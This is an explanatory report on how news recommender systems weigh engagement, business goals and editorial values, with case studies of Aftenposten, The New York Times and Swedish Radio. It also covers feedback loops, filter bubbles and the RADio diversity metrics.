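# What news recommender systems are set to pursue: engagement, organisational goals and editorial values, and their effects on feedback loops, diversity and polarisation

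## What a news recommender does and what it can be set to pursue

A news recommender is software that selects or orders news items for readers, usually differently for each reader. News aggregators such as Google News use recommenders, as do newspapers, broadcasters, newsletter services and social media platforms. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back more than thirty years to the Krakatoa Chronicle, an early personalised newspaper. Recommenders are needed because space is limited. The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day but can feature only 50 to 60 of them on its home page at a time, writes Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the newspaper, in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). A recommender makes part of the choice by scoring each story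 and putting those with the highest scores first.

The people who build the system decide what that number measures. Its objective is the quantity they design it to maximise, such as clicks, new subscriptions, a fair spread of viewpoints, or some mixture of these. The system learns from how readers react to what it shows them, so the choice of objective can change what people read and perhaps what they think.

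### One visit to a news site

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the recommender of Aftenposten, a leading Norwegian newspaper, in enough detail to follow a single visit, such as that of a subscriber who opens the mobile front page in the morning.

Editors have already filled a pool of candidate articles. Their rules guarantee a minimum number of articles of certain types, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long articles from some sections stay in the pool. Editors also place the first four articles on the page by hand, and three or four more at other positions. Software fills the rest, up to 90 per cent of the page.

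To do this, Aftenposten gives every article in the pool four scores, each from 0 to 100. The first reflects how many clicks the article has had recently. The second combines its publication time with a "news value", a number the journalist sets to show how important the story is. The third reflects its click-through rate on the front page, the share of displays that led to a click. These three scores are the same for every reader, but the fourth is personal. Aftenposten computes it by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. The method it uses, matrix factorisation, assigns each reader and each article a list of numbers, fitted so that combining a reader's list with an article's reproduces the recorded clicks. Combining the lists in the same way then predicts the reader's response to articles they haven't seen.

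The system adds up the four scores, sorts the articles by the total and displays them. It logs an impression for each article that appears on the subscriber's screen and a click for each one she opens, along with how far she scrolls into it and how long she stays. Every three hours it retrains the personal model on the last 21 days of subscribers' clicks, so the articles she opens can affect what she sees later the same day.

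Other publishers carry out these steps differently. The New York Times' help page *Personalization* lists reading history, location and stated interests as the data behind its recommendations. In the last stage of its home-page algorithms, editors can pin a story to the top, and filters push down stories the reader has already read. Researchers call this re-ranking, which means reordering a finished list to serve a further goal. *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design, tested at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet on a pool of 250 popular recent articles. It scores each article by its similarity to those in the reader's history, then multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the article ages. At the setting that worked best on past data, the factor halves about every 46 hours.

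### Why news is an awkward case

Most reader interactions with a news article happen within 48 hours of publication, according to an earlier review cited by Hertsch (2026) in *Kairos*, whereas a film can collect viewers for years. Hertsch points out that gathering enough clicks for classical collaborative filtering can take longer than the article stays relevant. Engineers call the lack of any history "cold start". Most shops and streaming services face it with a minority of their catalogue, but news sites face it constantly. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, call this "continuous item cold start".

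A news recommender has little information about either its readers or the articles. Most readers are anonymous and read only a few stories, according to *News Session-Based Recommendations using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and large portals add hundreds of new stories a day. *Contextual Hybrid Session-based News Recommendation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) adds that readers' interests are less stable in news than in entertainment, because breaking news or a reader's situation can override them.

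Developers work around this in several ways. Higley and colleagues built POPROX, a research platform that emails people a personal selection of Associated Press stories. They ruled out models that learn something about each article's identifier, because every article is new each day and such models would have no data on it. Their model instead turns headlines into lists of numbers and compares each new headline with those the reader has clicked. Hertsch and the Times both use a contextual bandit, which tries stories out and shifts towards those that do well with a given kind of reader. Hertsch's version adds a bonus for uncertainty to a story's score, which gives unfamiliar stories some early exposure. Aftenposten limits the problem by personalising only for subscribers and training the personal model only on articles with at least 100 clicks.

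In the first minutes after a story is published, a recommender has no click data for it but can use an editor's estimate of its importance. Aftenposten's journalists enter a second number for how long the story is likely to interest readers, and the newspaper presents such editorial signals as something the giant platforms lack. Editorial judgement can therefore be useful information for ranking stories, apart from any duty to inform the public.

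### Engagement, organisational goals and editorial values

A news recommender can be set to pursue three kinds of objective. Engagement is measured reader behaviour, such as clicks, reading time, likes and shares. The score that Kruse and colleagues compute, for example, represents only predicted engagement. An organisational goal is what the organisation running the recommender wants from it, such as advertising income, subscriptions or the fulfilment of a public-service duty. At VG, a Norwegian online newspaper, an algorithm picks some of the paywalled lifestyle, sport and entertainment articles for the front page. It ranks them by how likely they are to entice a reader to subscribe, according to *Empowering Editors* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2024). An editorial value is a journalistic standard for choosing and ordering news, such as importance, timeliness or a range of viewpoints.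 Swedish Radio's journalists label their stories by the public-service goals each one addresses, and the broadcaster's algorithm uses the labels (*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, 2025).

These categories overlap, mostly because engagement is easy to measure and is often used as a proxy for something harder to measure. Aftenposten tracks clicks partly because it assumes that people who read more are less likely to cancel. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, note that subscription services need to keep their customers, that current designs handle such long-term outcomes poorly, and that in many settings optimising content does not directly produce revenue. Klimashevskaia and colleagues likewise warn that a higher click-through rate does not necessarily make a recommender more profitable.

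Whether engagement, organisational goals and editorial values favour the same story can depend on details that have little to do with the journalism. For example, a newspaper might publish a paywalled report on plans to close a regional hospital. All three objectives favour showing it to a non-subscriber who lives nearby and reads health news, because she will probably click, she may subscribe to read on, and the editors think the story is important. If the report were free, ranking by expected subscriptions would no longer favour it. For a reader who had skipped every health story for a month, predicted engagement with the paywalled report would be much lower, but the story would be just as important.

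Newsrooms face such conflicts in practice. The Times guarantees some stories a minimum number of impressions before the algorithm takes over, and Yang acknowledges that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement. A system's measure of similarity can also conflict with editorial judgement. An interviewee in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommenders, recalled a system that linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The system rated the two as similar, but the editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate.

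### Putting two aims into one score

The commonest way to pursue two aims at once is a weighted sum. For article *i* and reader *u*:

score(*i*, *u*) = (1 − *w*) × *E*(*i*, *u*) + *w* × *V*(*i*, *u*)

Here *E* is predicted engagement, *V* is a second value such as editorial importance or the chance of a subscription, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The ranking follows engagement alone at *w* = 0 and ignores it at *w* = 1. In between, one extra point of *V* makes up for a loss of *w*/(1 − *w*) points of *E*, which is a quarter of a point at *w* = 0.2, one point at *w* = 0.5 and four points at *w* = 0.8. This exchange rate is meaningful only if *E* and *V* are on comparable scales, which is why Aftenposten converts every component to a range from 0 to 100.

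Even a small weight for personalisation can change the order in which Aftenposten ranks articles. Before it introduced personalisation, recent popularity counted for 0.50 of an article's total score, recency and news value together for 0.25, and click-through rate for 0.25. In the personalised version that Holzleitner and colleagues studied, the personal score has a weight of 0.20 and the other weights shrink in proportion, to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. If article A has a common score (the score without personalisation) of 65 and article B has 50, A ranks first without personalisation. For a reader whose personal scores are 20 for A and 90 for B, the totals become 56 and 58, so B ranks first. But the personal score can never shift a total by more than 20 points, so an article that leads by more than 25 points in the common score stays ahead for every reader. The team chose a low weight because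 with a high one, readers might miss very recent or trending news outside their usual habits.

Most of the other 0.80 also comes from clicks rather than from editors, because popularity and click-through rate measure what other readers click on. With the personal score included, clicks account for 0.80 of the total. Recency and news value together account for 0.20, slightly less than before. Aftenposten's editors exert their influence mainly through the pool of articles and the positions they fill by hand.

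A weighted sum has two further limits. First, a high score on one quantity can make up for a low score on another, so a story that is likely enough to be clicked can rank high even if its editorial value is zero. A newsroom that finds this unacceptable needs a firm rule, such as a pin or a guaranteed minimum. Second, the sum scores each article separately, but variety is a property of the whole list. Five excellent articles about the same trial make a monotonous page, so variety is usually added through re-ranking.

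### What feeds back into what

In a feedback loop, recommendations shape readers' behaviour, which shapes the next recommendations. The term covers several different cycles, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most certain feedback loop runs through the training data. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, explain that recommenders retrain on reactions to their own predictions and that only recommended items receive feedback. A story that the system ranks low gets few clicks, so the next round of training data contains little evidence that anybody wanted it. This can happen even if readers don't change. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this loop from a similar one in which recommendations alter the record of a person. The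 time someone spends on football depends on how much football the page offered, so their profile can change even when their taste does not.

Readers' tastes and opinions may also actually change, which is the cycle that worries people most. This is hard to detect in click logs, because a reader who opens more football stories each month may have grown fonder of football or may just have seen more of it. Telling the two apart takes a survey or an experiment. Pagan and colleagues also describe a cycle in which people the system serves badly leave, so the remaining data describe only those who stayed.

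Finally, publishers may change what they produce. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* treats journalists' adaptation to audience feedback as a separate loop, which existed long before recommenders but has become faster and more precise. If clicks determine how many readers see a story, editors have a reason to commission stories that get clicks. This changes the stories the recommender can choose from, so a reader's page can become narrower even if the ranking formula stays the same.

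None of these cycles has to escalate. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop dampens it, as a thermostat does. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* gives the example of a reader who is shown more and more sport, tires of it and clicks on something else, which leads the system to recommend less sport. VG's algorithm has a small balancing mechanism, which stops it recommending articles that a reader has repeatedly seen and ignored. A stable loop can still be harmful, though, because a system can settle into a biased state, as Pagan and colleagues point out.

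### Diversity, polarisation and the filter bubble

Exposure diversity is the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints in the items shown to a reader. Consumption diversity is the variety in the items the reader opens. The two can differ, since a page may offer politics, science, culture and sport to someone who opens only the sport. Holzleitner and colleagues measure both, treating exposure diversity as a sign of wide access to information and consumption diversity as a sign of how well informed readers are. A recommender controls exposure diversity directly but affects consumption diversity only through the reader's choices.

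Variety for one reader also differs from variety across all readers. Kruse and colleagues call the first diversity, meaning how dissimilar the items in a list are, and the second coverage, meaning how much of the pool reaches at least one reader. In their offline comparison, a list of the most-clicked articles had the most diverse top five of any method, but its coverage was 0.02, or five articles in a pool of 250, because every reader got the same five. Conversely, if every reader gets a narrow list on a different subject, coverage is high but diversity is low, and readers have little news in common.

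Polarisation can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarisation is the movement of people's political opinions towards opposite extremes. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Two neighbours can keep their views on taxation unchanged for ten years and still come to despise each other's parties, so a study that measures only opinions may miss a change in feelings.

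The best-known prediction about personalisation comes from *The Filter Bubble* (2011), in which the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that it would increasingly show people what fits their past choices and views, cut them off from whatever challenges them, and isolate them intellectually. His examples were striking but informal. In one, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution, and only one got prominent links about it. This example concerns web search rather than news recommenders, and a comparison of two people cannot show a general pattern.

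The effect may not follow automatically. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* argues that boredom sets limits, that the influence of repeated exposure on attitudes levels off, and that a news site has only so many articles on any topic with a given slant. Many systems also add random items or cap the share of personalised ones. But these arguments only concern what is likely, and reinforcing loops do sometimes spin out of control, according to the same article.

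The filter bubble hypothesis can be tested as four causal claims. Personalising news for engagement narrows what readers see, seeing a narrower range leads them to open a narrower range, this narrower reading shifts their opinions or hardens their feelings towards the other side, and enough of these shifts polarise a society. Any of these claims could be false, and a study of one doesn't settle the others. If the pursuit of engagement causes the narrowing, a recommender that gives more weight to editorial values, such as a range of viewpoints, should produce less of it.

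## How news organisations choose the goals of their recommenders

In most news organisations, editors, engineers, product managers and commercial staff negotiate how much weight a recommender gives to editorial values. They can only build in goals that somebody has found a way to measure. For the most recent account of these negotiations, *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Jasmin Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine organisations: two public broadcasters (the BBC and the Dutch NOS), the LA Times, Der Spiegel, three publishing groups (JP/Politiken, DPG Media and Schibsted) and two aggregators (Ground News and Cafeyn).

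The interviews lasted between 22 and 56 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and agreed on 84 per cent of the codes, then on 96 per cent after discussing their differences. The team recruited people through its own contacts and their referrals, and every organisation is European or North American. The study therefore gives a good idea of the range of practices, but not of how common each one is.

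Some organisations choose not to personalise news at all. Seven of the nine organisations personalised news somewhere, but one had recently removed its personal recommendations after six months. An engineer there said the recommendations went against the organisation's "ethos", which was that everybody should get the same newspaper. A product manager at another organisation gave more practical reasons, saying "we're just not a tech company" and that it did not want to collect the personal data.

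Where recommenders are in use, editors shape them mainly through business rules, which are fixed instructions that filter or reorder the model's recommendations. Twelve of the 15 interviewees mentioned them. Some rules are simple, such as an expiry time for weather stories. Others protect the organisation's reputation. One interviewee's employer never tells people "if you liked this politics show, try these", because it does not want to promote a political persuasion. The same interviewee complained that different teams had each written their own versions of such rules. A recommender trained on clicks can therefore behave quite differently from what its formula alone would produce, and engineers may have no single place to look up everything it is meant to do.

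Nine interviewees talked about diversity, variously as an aim of the system, a business rule or something to check afterwards. One linked it to traffic, saying that too many articles about wars tire readers and reduce visits per user. This argument for variety rests on engagement, so it gives no reason to recommend a viewpoint that few people want to read. Two others wanted more variety in the stance or source of articles on the same topic, which is closer to what critics of filter bubbles have in mind.

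Data also influences the newsroom. Three organisations had dashboards that helped engineers explain the recommender to editors. One product manager described using such tools to show editors that an article they had expected to do well had not attracted young readers. At another organisation, editors reviewed recommendations on screen to catch inappropriate pairings.

These accounts all come from technical staff, and editors might describe their own power differently. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) argues that individual journalists have little say in the design of these tools unless their employer sets up a way for them to give feedback. It calls for building in journalistic values from the start, whereas many business rules adjust a list the recommender has already produced. *Balancing Needs and Values* (van Es and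 Nguyen, 2026) found a tendency in the Netherlands to favour technical aspects that serve immediate business goals. It attributes this to practical reasons rather than bad intentions or a lack of interest in other values.

One of these practical reasons is probably how quickly results can be measured. A product manager told Kareem and colleagues that their "biggest pain point" was that they wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform but could optimise only for fairly short-term results, such as clicks and plays. Interviews are good evidence of such limits and of what staff intend, but they cannot show whether readers of a carefully constrained recommender see more varied news, because none of these studies compared what readers saw.

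### What has changed since 2019

Bodó's *Selling News to Audiences* (2019) draws on 16 interviews with editors, journalists, technologists and business staff at European public broadcasters and commercial quality news organisations. Bodó distinguishes two reasons to personalise. Under the "platform logic", a company personalises to produce engagement and sells the resulting audience to advertisers. Under the "news logic", it personalises to sell news to the audience, so it cares more about long-term loyalty than about the next click. Bodó found that these organisations followed the news logic.

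The staff interviewed in 2026 still wanted reader loyalty, and some still had to settle for clicks. The share of the page that software arranges has changed more than these goals. Swedish Radio ranked all its online news by hand until 2020, and Aftenposten began experimenting with personalisation only in 2023. For years, The New York Times had a single algorithmic module, fairly low on its home page. By October 2024, according to Yang's article for Nieman Lab, algorithms helped to fill nearly half of the page, including some of its most visible parts.

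News organisations still vary a great deal in how much they personalise. Reuters Institute's *Personalised news* describes Canada's Globe and Mail as almost entirely driven by algorithms, with editors always choosing the top three stories, while Sky News in Britain does not personalise its home page at all. In a survey of media leaders cited in Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation*, 80 per cent said AI would be somewhat or very important for distributing and recommending news in 2025. But this was a forecast, and adoption can reverse, as it did at the organisation that dropped personalisation after six months.

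Some of the apparent change between the two sets of interviews may come from differences in who was interviewed. Bodó spoke to people across the business at European quality media, while Kareem and colleagues spoke only to technical staff and included American organisations and aggregators.

### How income and duty become targets

How a news site makes money affects what it wants readers to do. In an invented example, a site shows each of two articles 10,000 times to non-subscribers. A celebrity quiz gets 800 clicks and one new subscription, and an investigation into care homes gets 200 clicks and five subscriptions. If a click earns 2 cents in advertising, the quiz brings in €16 and the investigation €4, so a site funded only by advertising would rank the quiz first. If a subscription is also worth €100, the totals become €116 and €504 and the investigation ranks first, though neither calculation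 takes its public importance into account.

Clicks are an imperfect target even for advertising, because an app that judges articles by clicks alone could miss income. Holzleitner and colleagues review a 2021 study by Iizuka and colleagues of Japan's most popular news app, which places advertisements between articles. In the app's logs, low-quality articles often got many clicks, but people were less likely to read them to the end. In a large A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a service, the researchers restricted one group's recommendations to high-quality articles. That group had a higher click-through rate, and advertisers made more sales.

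Aftenposten uses different rankings to attract new subscribers and to keep existing ones. In The Fix's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025), Hanna Lind Jørgensen, a data analyst at its parent company Schibsted, explains that "sales rankers" fill certain positions for non-subscribers with articles likely to make them subscribe, much as VG's algorithm does. She says these rankers raised subscriptions by up to 11 per cent in controlled tests. For existing subscribers, Aftenposten still relies on the assumption that engaged readers stay. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly measured whether personalisation reduces cancellations, since this would need a much longer study.

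The same team describes how Aftenposten chose its weights. A data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the news desk and the developers of Schibsted's recommendation system set them by judgement, watched how readers responded and regularly checked the results with the newsroom. Journalists, salespeople and data scientists also used different measures of success. For example, journalists want many people to read a story, while a paywall earns money by restricting who can read it. Holzleitner and colleagues add that someone has to monitor the figures to stop journalists from gaming the system for short-term gains. Where journalists set a story's news value themselves, a reporter could rate every story as important.

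Aggregators collect other publishers' stories, and the large ones have usually judged their recommenders by engagement. Google News is the best-documented case. In a 2007 study, its collaborative filtering got 38 per cent more clicks than a list of recently popular stories. In 2010 Google tested a revised system on 10,000 users for 34 days. Holzleitner and colleagues report that clicks on the recommended stories rose by 30 per cent, but clicks on the site as a whole did not, apparently because the better recommendations took traffic from other sections. People also visited 14 per cent more often. The new system was therefore a large improvement, a moderate one or none, depending on which of these measures Google had made its target. Both aggregators in the 2026 interviews also applied business rules based on their organisation's values.

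Public broadcasters have a duty to serve everyone, which is harder to measure than sales. One common measure is how much of the catalogue gets recommended. *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) reports that the German broadcaster ZDF automatically recommends 20 per cent of its video catalogue every day and that viewers use these programmes. Its other main figures are for engagement. Automatic recommendations account for half of the viewing that begins on the start page, and 60 per cent of smart-TV users click on personalised ones. ZDF's stated goal is to automate and personalise the service almost completely while complying with its public-service remit. ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, also tests video recommenders on both coverage and engagement. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) considers coverage,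 diversity and bias towards popular programmes. Both broadcasters' examples are video services, so their targets may not suit short-lived news.

Kareem and colleagues report that public broadcasters personalise news less than other organisations do. They attribute this partly to the fact that broadcasters often do not know who is visiting, whereas subscribers have to log in. Otherwise they found fairly small differences between public and private organisations, which build their values into recommenders in similar ways. How an organisation is funded seems to explain its recommender's main target better than it explains the rules around that target.

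### Swedish Radio: editors supply the score

Swedish Radio built its recommender around editors' ratings, as its head of digital news development explains in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (Zachrison, 2020). Reporters file stories as audio clips, typically one or two minutes long, and a duty editor rates each clip on three criteria before publication.

The editor rates a story's magnitude at one of four levels. An "extraordinary" story dominates the day, a "large" one is an exclusive or concerns many people, a "standard" one meets the basic requirements of news, and a "light" one adds variety. The editor then assesses public-service values, such as whether the reporter was on location, whether affected people speak, and whether the story comes from a rarely covered community. The editor also considers whether the story has strong emotions or compelling audio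 storytelling, and whether it arose through dialogue with listeners. The editor can also shorten a story's life span, such as for a traffic report, or lengthen it, such as for an investigation.

The algorithm turns these ratings into points and uses them to rank clips in playlists and on websites. A clip's points start to fall as soon as it is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with strong public-service values might start with 25 points and lead the page on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a fresh clip with average ratings will overtake it.

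The score that Zachrison describes does not use listeners' behaviour, so clicks cannot move a clip up the order and start a feedback loop. Editors control the order through their ratings, and he mentions no button for pinning a clip to the top. Swedish Radio leaves the ratings to local desks, partly to avoid a bias towards the big cities. In the first version, everyone who opened a given playlist got the clips in the same order. Zachrison hoped to add personalised playlists later, while respecting listeners' right to remain anonymous.

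The system depends on editors using the whole scale, but at first they rated most clips "standard". If every clip has the same rating and life span, the algorithm simply lists them from newest to oldest. The broadcaster nevertheless expanded the system, which began in 26 local newsrooms. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) puts the number at 33.

Zachrison writes that the ratings encouraged reporters to leave the office more often, because being on location counts towards the score. He was describing his own employer's project, and he cites an internal evaluation without giving figures. But *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, also found less desk-bound reporting and more creative use of sound. It attributes the system's main effects on the organisation to the rating categories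 rather than the sorting. The categories rewarded certain kinds of work, and the data they produced let managers audit that work continuously and intervene. *Managing Public Service*, an earlier study based on observation and interviews with managers, also found that managers used the project to collect data about journalists' activities. An editorial objective can therefore change what journalists produce even if it has little effect on the order in which listeners hear it.

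### The New York Times: editors set limits on an engagement algorithm

The New York Times gives engagement a much larger role. Editors either choose the pool of stories for each algorithmic module or set the rules that fill it. A contextual bandit then usually ranks the pool by how likely stories are to engage readers, and the newsroom can add a measure of importance. Editors can provide this measure by ranking the stories themselves, or the software can infer it from how long a story has held a prominent place on the home page. Inferring importance saves work, but it measures editors' judgement only if editors chose those places. If an algorithm chose them, its past decisions would be counted as editorial judgement.

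Editors can overrule the ranking in several ways. According to Yang's account for Nieman Lab, the Times developed some of these because its newsroom was unhappy with the earlier tools. A pinned story stays at the top for every reader until an editor unpins it, which home-page editors found too blunt. Engineers therefore added "exposure boosting", in which a story starts at the top and moves down at a speed the editors choose, until the bandit algorithm determines its position. The Times added guaranteed minimum exposure in response to another complaint, that some stories might hardly appear at all.

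Editors also help decide how long the system keeps showing a story to a reader who does not click on it. The system removes a story after the reader has seen it several times, but counting every impression made the page change too quickly for frequent visitors, which Yang calls a "slot machine" effect. The Times now counts impressions close together as one. For people who visit rarely, it replaces a story after a set time even if they have not reached the impression limit. Editors choose both intervals using their own judgement and the results of A/B tests.

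One obstacle was that journalists couldn't see what the algorithm was doing. The page hides stories a person has already read, so reporters who looked for their own work often failed to find it. The Times built a browser extension that shows editors every story in each module's pool and lets them preview the versions under test. After these changes, the Times made algorithmic ranking permanent in its features module in spring 2024. Yang reports that editors had to make a third fewer daily updates to the module and that overall engagement rose. These are the company's own results, and Yang gives no figures on whether readers saw a wider range of subjects or viewpoints.

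The New York Times sets a further limit on personalisation, promising on its help page "a shared news judgment for the most important news of the day". Engagement therefore has most influence in the modules around the main news, although editors can also use algorithms to add related coverage during a major event.

### Making editorial judgement explicit

Both systems require editors to spell out judgements they used to make by instinct. Staff at the BBC describe the same difficulty in *Recommenders with values*. Data scientists and editorial staff there needed a common language for objectives and solutions before they could build a recommender together. BBC News Labs' *Editorial control of news curation for personalisation* describes a prototype, inspired by Swedish Radio's tool, in which journalists define how to select audio clips and preview the different experiences that result. The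 preview could help an editor notice an unwanted result before any listener hears it.

In a newer project, a group of European public-service newsrooms uses a large language model to help editors find articles that match public-service values instead of articles likely to attract clicks, according to a short description from Yepnews. These values include relevance across borders, depth of analysis and attention to rarely heard voices. Having a model rate articles could save the time that Swedish Radio's duty editors spend on ratings, and the model might use more of the scale than they did. But Bastian and colleagues point out that a newsroom can specify a ranking formula exactly, whereas a language model remains a black box even when journalists write its instructions. Editors who delegate the rating still choose the values, but they have less control over what counts as meeting them.

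## Turning editorial values into numbers

A newsroom that wants its recommender to pursue an editorial value has to decide what to count. This is hard for diversity because people can mean different things by it. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people at three Dutch public organisations: a broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. They showed each person 15 items their organisation might offer and asked for a diverse selection of five, without explaining what "diverse" meant.

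All but one of the interviewees mentioned balancing topics or categories, but their other tactics differed. Some chose items that were unlike one another, and some looked for variety within a single item, such as a political programme with guests from many of the major parties. Others started from the user, so a selection could count as diverse either because people would recognise themselves in it or because it went beyond their usual interests. Others compared the selection with society and wanted either to reflect it, for example by giving parties space in proportion to their seats, or to counter it by favouring groups that get little attention.

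Interviewees sometimes wanted less variety. The news organisation, for instance, did not want the quality of its articles to vary. Vrijenhoek and colleagues concluded that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely and that each organisation should work out its own. Twelve interviews cannot show how common each meaning is, but they do show that the word is ambiguous even inside one organisation. An employee of the broadcaster said that colleagues confused giving different people different programmes with covering one topic from several perspectives.

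A larger group had already reached a similar view in *Diversity in News Recommendations* (Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto that came out of a November 2019 meeting of 22 researchers from computer science, the social sciences and law at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They argued that recommenders should strengthen public values as well as earn clicks, but that no single measure of diversity can serve as the gold standard. They also warned that maximising an arbitrary measure could fragment and polarise the supply of news. For example, a system that made the articles in a list as different as possible might pick the two most extreme columns on immigration and skip everything in between.

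### Four theories of democracy

If diversity is a means to something else, a newsroom has to know what it wants diversity for. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, drew possible purposes from democratic theory. Theories of democracy differ in how much they require of citizens, and so in what news citizens would need. She worked out three of these theories in detail and sketched a fourth.

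In liberal theory, individual freedom comes first and voting is a citizen's main political act. People may read what they like as long as they know enough to vote and hear about serious crises. Helberger accepts that this could mean mostly cat videos and celebrity news. A recommender based on this theory should follow readers' interests and let readers change how it works. It must not deliberately exclude any opinion, though it doesn't have to find an audience for every one.

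In participatory theory, citizens help to run their community, so they should not ignore politics. Editors may decide what people ought to know, and the recommender may nudge someone who reads only about sport towards political news. Its recommendations should represent the main viewpoints in society fairly and in proportion.

Deliberative theory starts from the idea that people form their opinions by arguing with one another. Readers therefore need to see views that oppose their own, and each view deserves equal space however many people hold it. Personalisation can help, because a system can use a record of what someone has read to find arguments they have missed.

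Critical theorists object that calm, reasonable debate tends to favour those who already have power. A recommender based on their view would direct readers towards marginalised voices, including angry ones.

The table lists the stories each kind of recommender would favour. The last column applies the theories to an invented case, a plan to close a regional hospital.

| Theory | Stories it favours | Coverage of the hospital closure |
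|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Whatever matches the reader's interests; prominent topics; the main political issues, especially before elections | A report for people who follow health news or live nearby |
| Participatory | Political news and background; the main viewpoints in proportion; engaging pieces for a broad public | An explainer for everyone in the region, with the date of the public meeting |
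| Deliberative | Balanced articles, commentary and discussion; a range of sources; equal space for different groups | The health authority's case and the campaigners' case, at equal length |
| Critical | Less popular stories; minority and marginalised voices; provocative and emotional pieces | A furious account by a hospital cleaner whom nobody had interviewed |

These theories also lead to different conclusions about filter bubbles. From a liberal point of view, a narrow selection may help someone become an expert, and Helberger suggests calling such selections "expertise bubbles". From a deliberative point of view, a selection that shields people from disagreement is a serious threat. Participatory and critical theorists might welcome some bubbles, because members of a marginalised group can gain the confidence to speak out by first talking among themselves. Evidence that a recommender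 narrows what people read is therefore not enough to show that it harms democracy.

In Helberger's liberal model, a recommender has to reflect what readers freely choose, protect their privacy and stay independent of advertisers and political parties. She thinks the first wave of recommenders broadly fitted this model. But clicks can misrepresent what people want, so a high click-through rate alone is not enough to meet it.

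### Five measures

Helberger then worked with computer scientists and communication researchers to make these expectations measurable. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposed five measures, but they used different scales and mostly ignored the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt them around a single formula. *RADio\** (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) is a longer version with more tests and advice for newsrooms.

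Each RADio measure compares a list of recommendations with something else:

- Calibration compares the list with the reader's own history, by topic or by how difficult the articles are to read.
- Fragmentation compares the lists of two readers. It counts news events rather than articles, so two people who get different reports on the same strike still have that event in common.
- Activation compares the emotional strength of the recommended articles with that of all the articles available.
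- Representation compares the viewpoints in the list with those in the pool of available articles.
- Alternative voices compares how often people from minority and majority groups appear in the list and in the pool. It concerns who holds a view, whereas representation concerns the view itself.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues set out the values each theory calls for. "High" means a large distance from the comparison, not a better result, and a dash means the theory sets no target.

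| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

The participatory column shows why calibration needs separate rows for topic and difficulty. Everyone should get the important topics, whatever they usually read, but each person should get them at a level they can follow. In the representation row, "reflective" means each viewpoint gets space in proportion to how common it is, "equal" means every viewpoint gets the same space, and "inverse" means the rarest viewpoints get the most space.

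### The formula

RADio treats both sides of each comparison as distributions, meaning lists of shares that add up to one. Call the comparison *P* and the recommendations *Q*, and let *M* be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*x*) log₂[*P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*x*) log₂[*Q*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)]

where the sums run over all the categories *x*, such as topics or viewpoints. RADio reports the square root of this number. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

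Suppose half the articles in the pool favour a new motorway and half oppose it, but 80 per cent of a reader's list favours it. *P* is (0.5, 0.5), *Q* is (0.8, 0.2) and *M* is (0.65, 0.35). The sum for the pool is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35), or about 0.068. The sum for the list is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35), or about 0.078. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.073 bits, and its square root is 0.27.

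The 2020 measures of calibration and representation used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and changes if *P* and *Q* are swapped. The Jensen-Shannon version has neither problem, so its scores are easier to compare and to explain to editors. RADio also mixes a tiny share of each distribution into the other, so that a category missing from one does not cause a division by zero.

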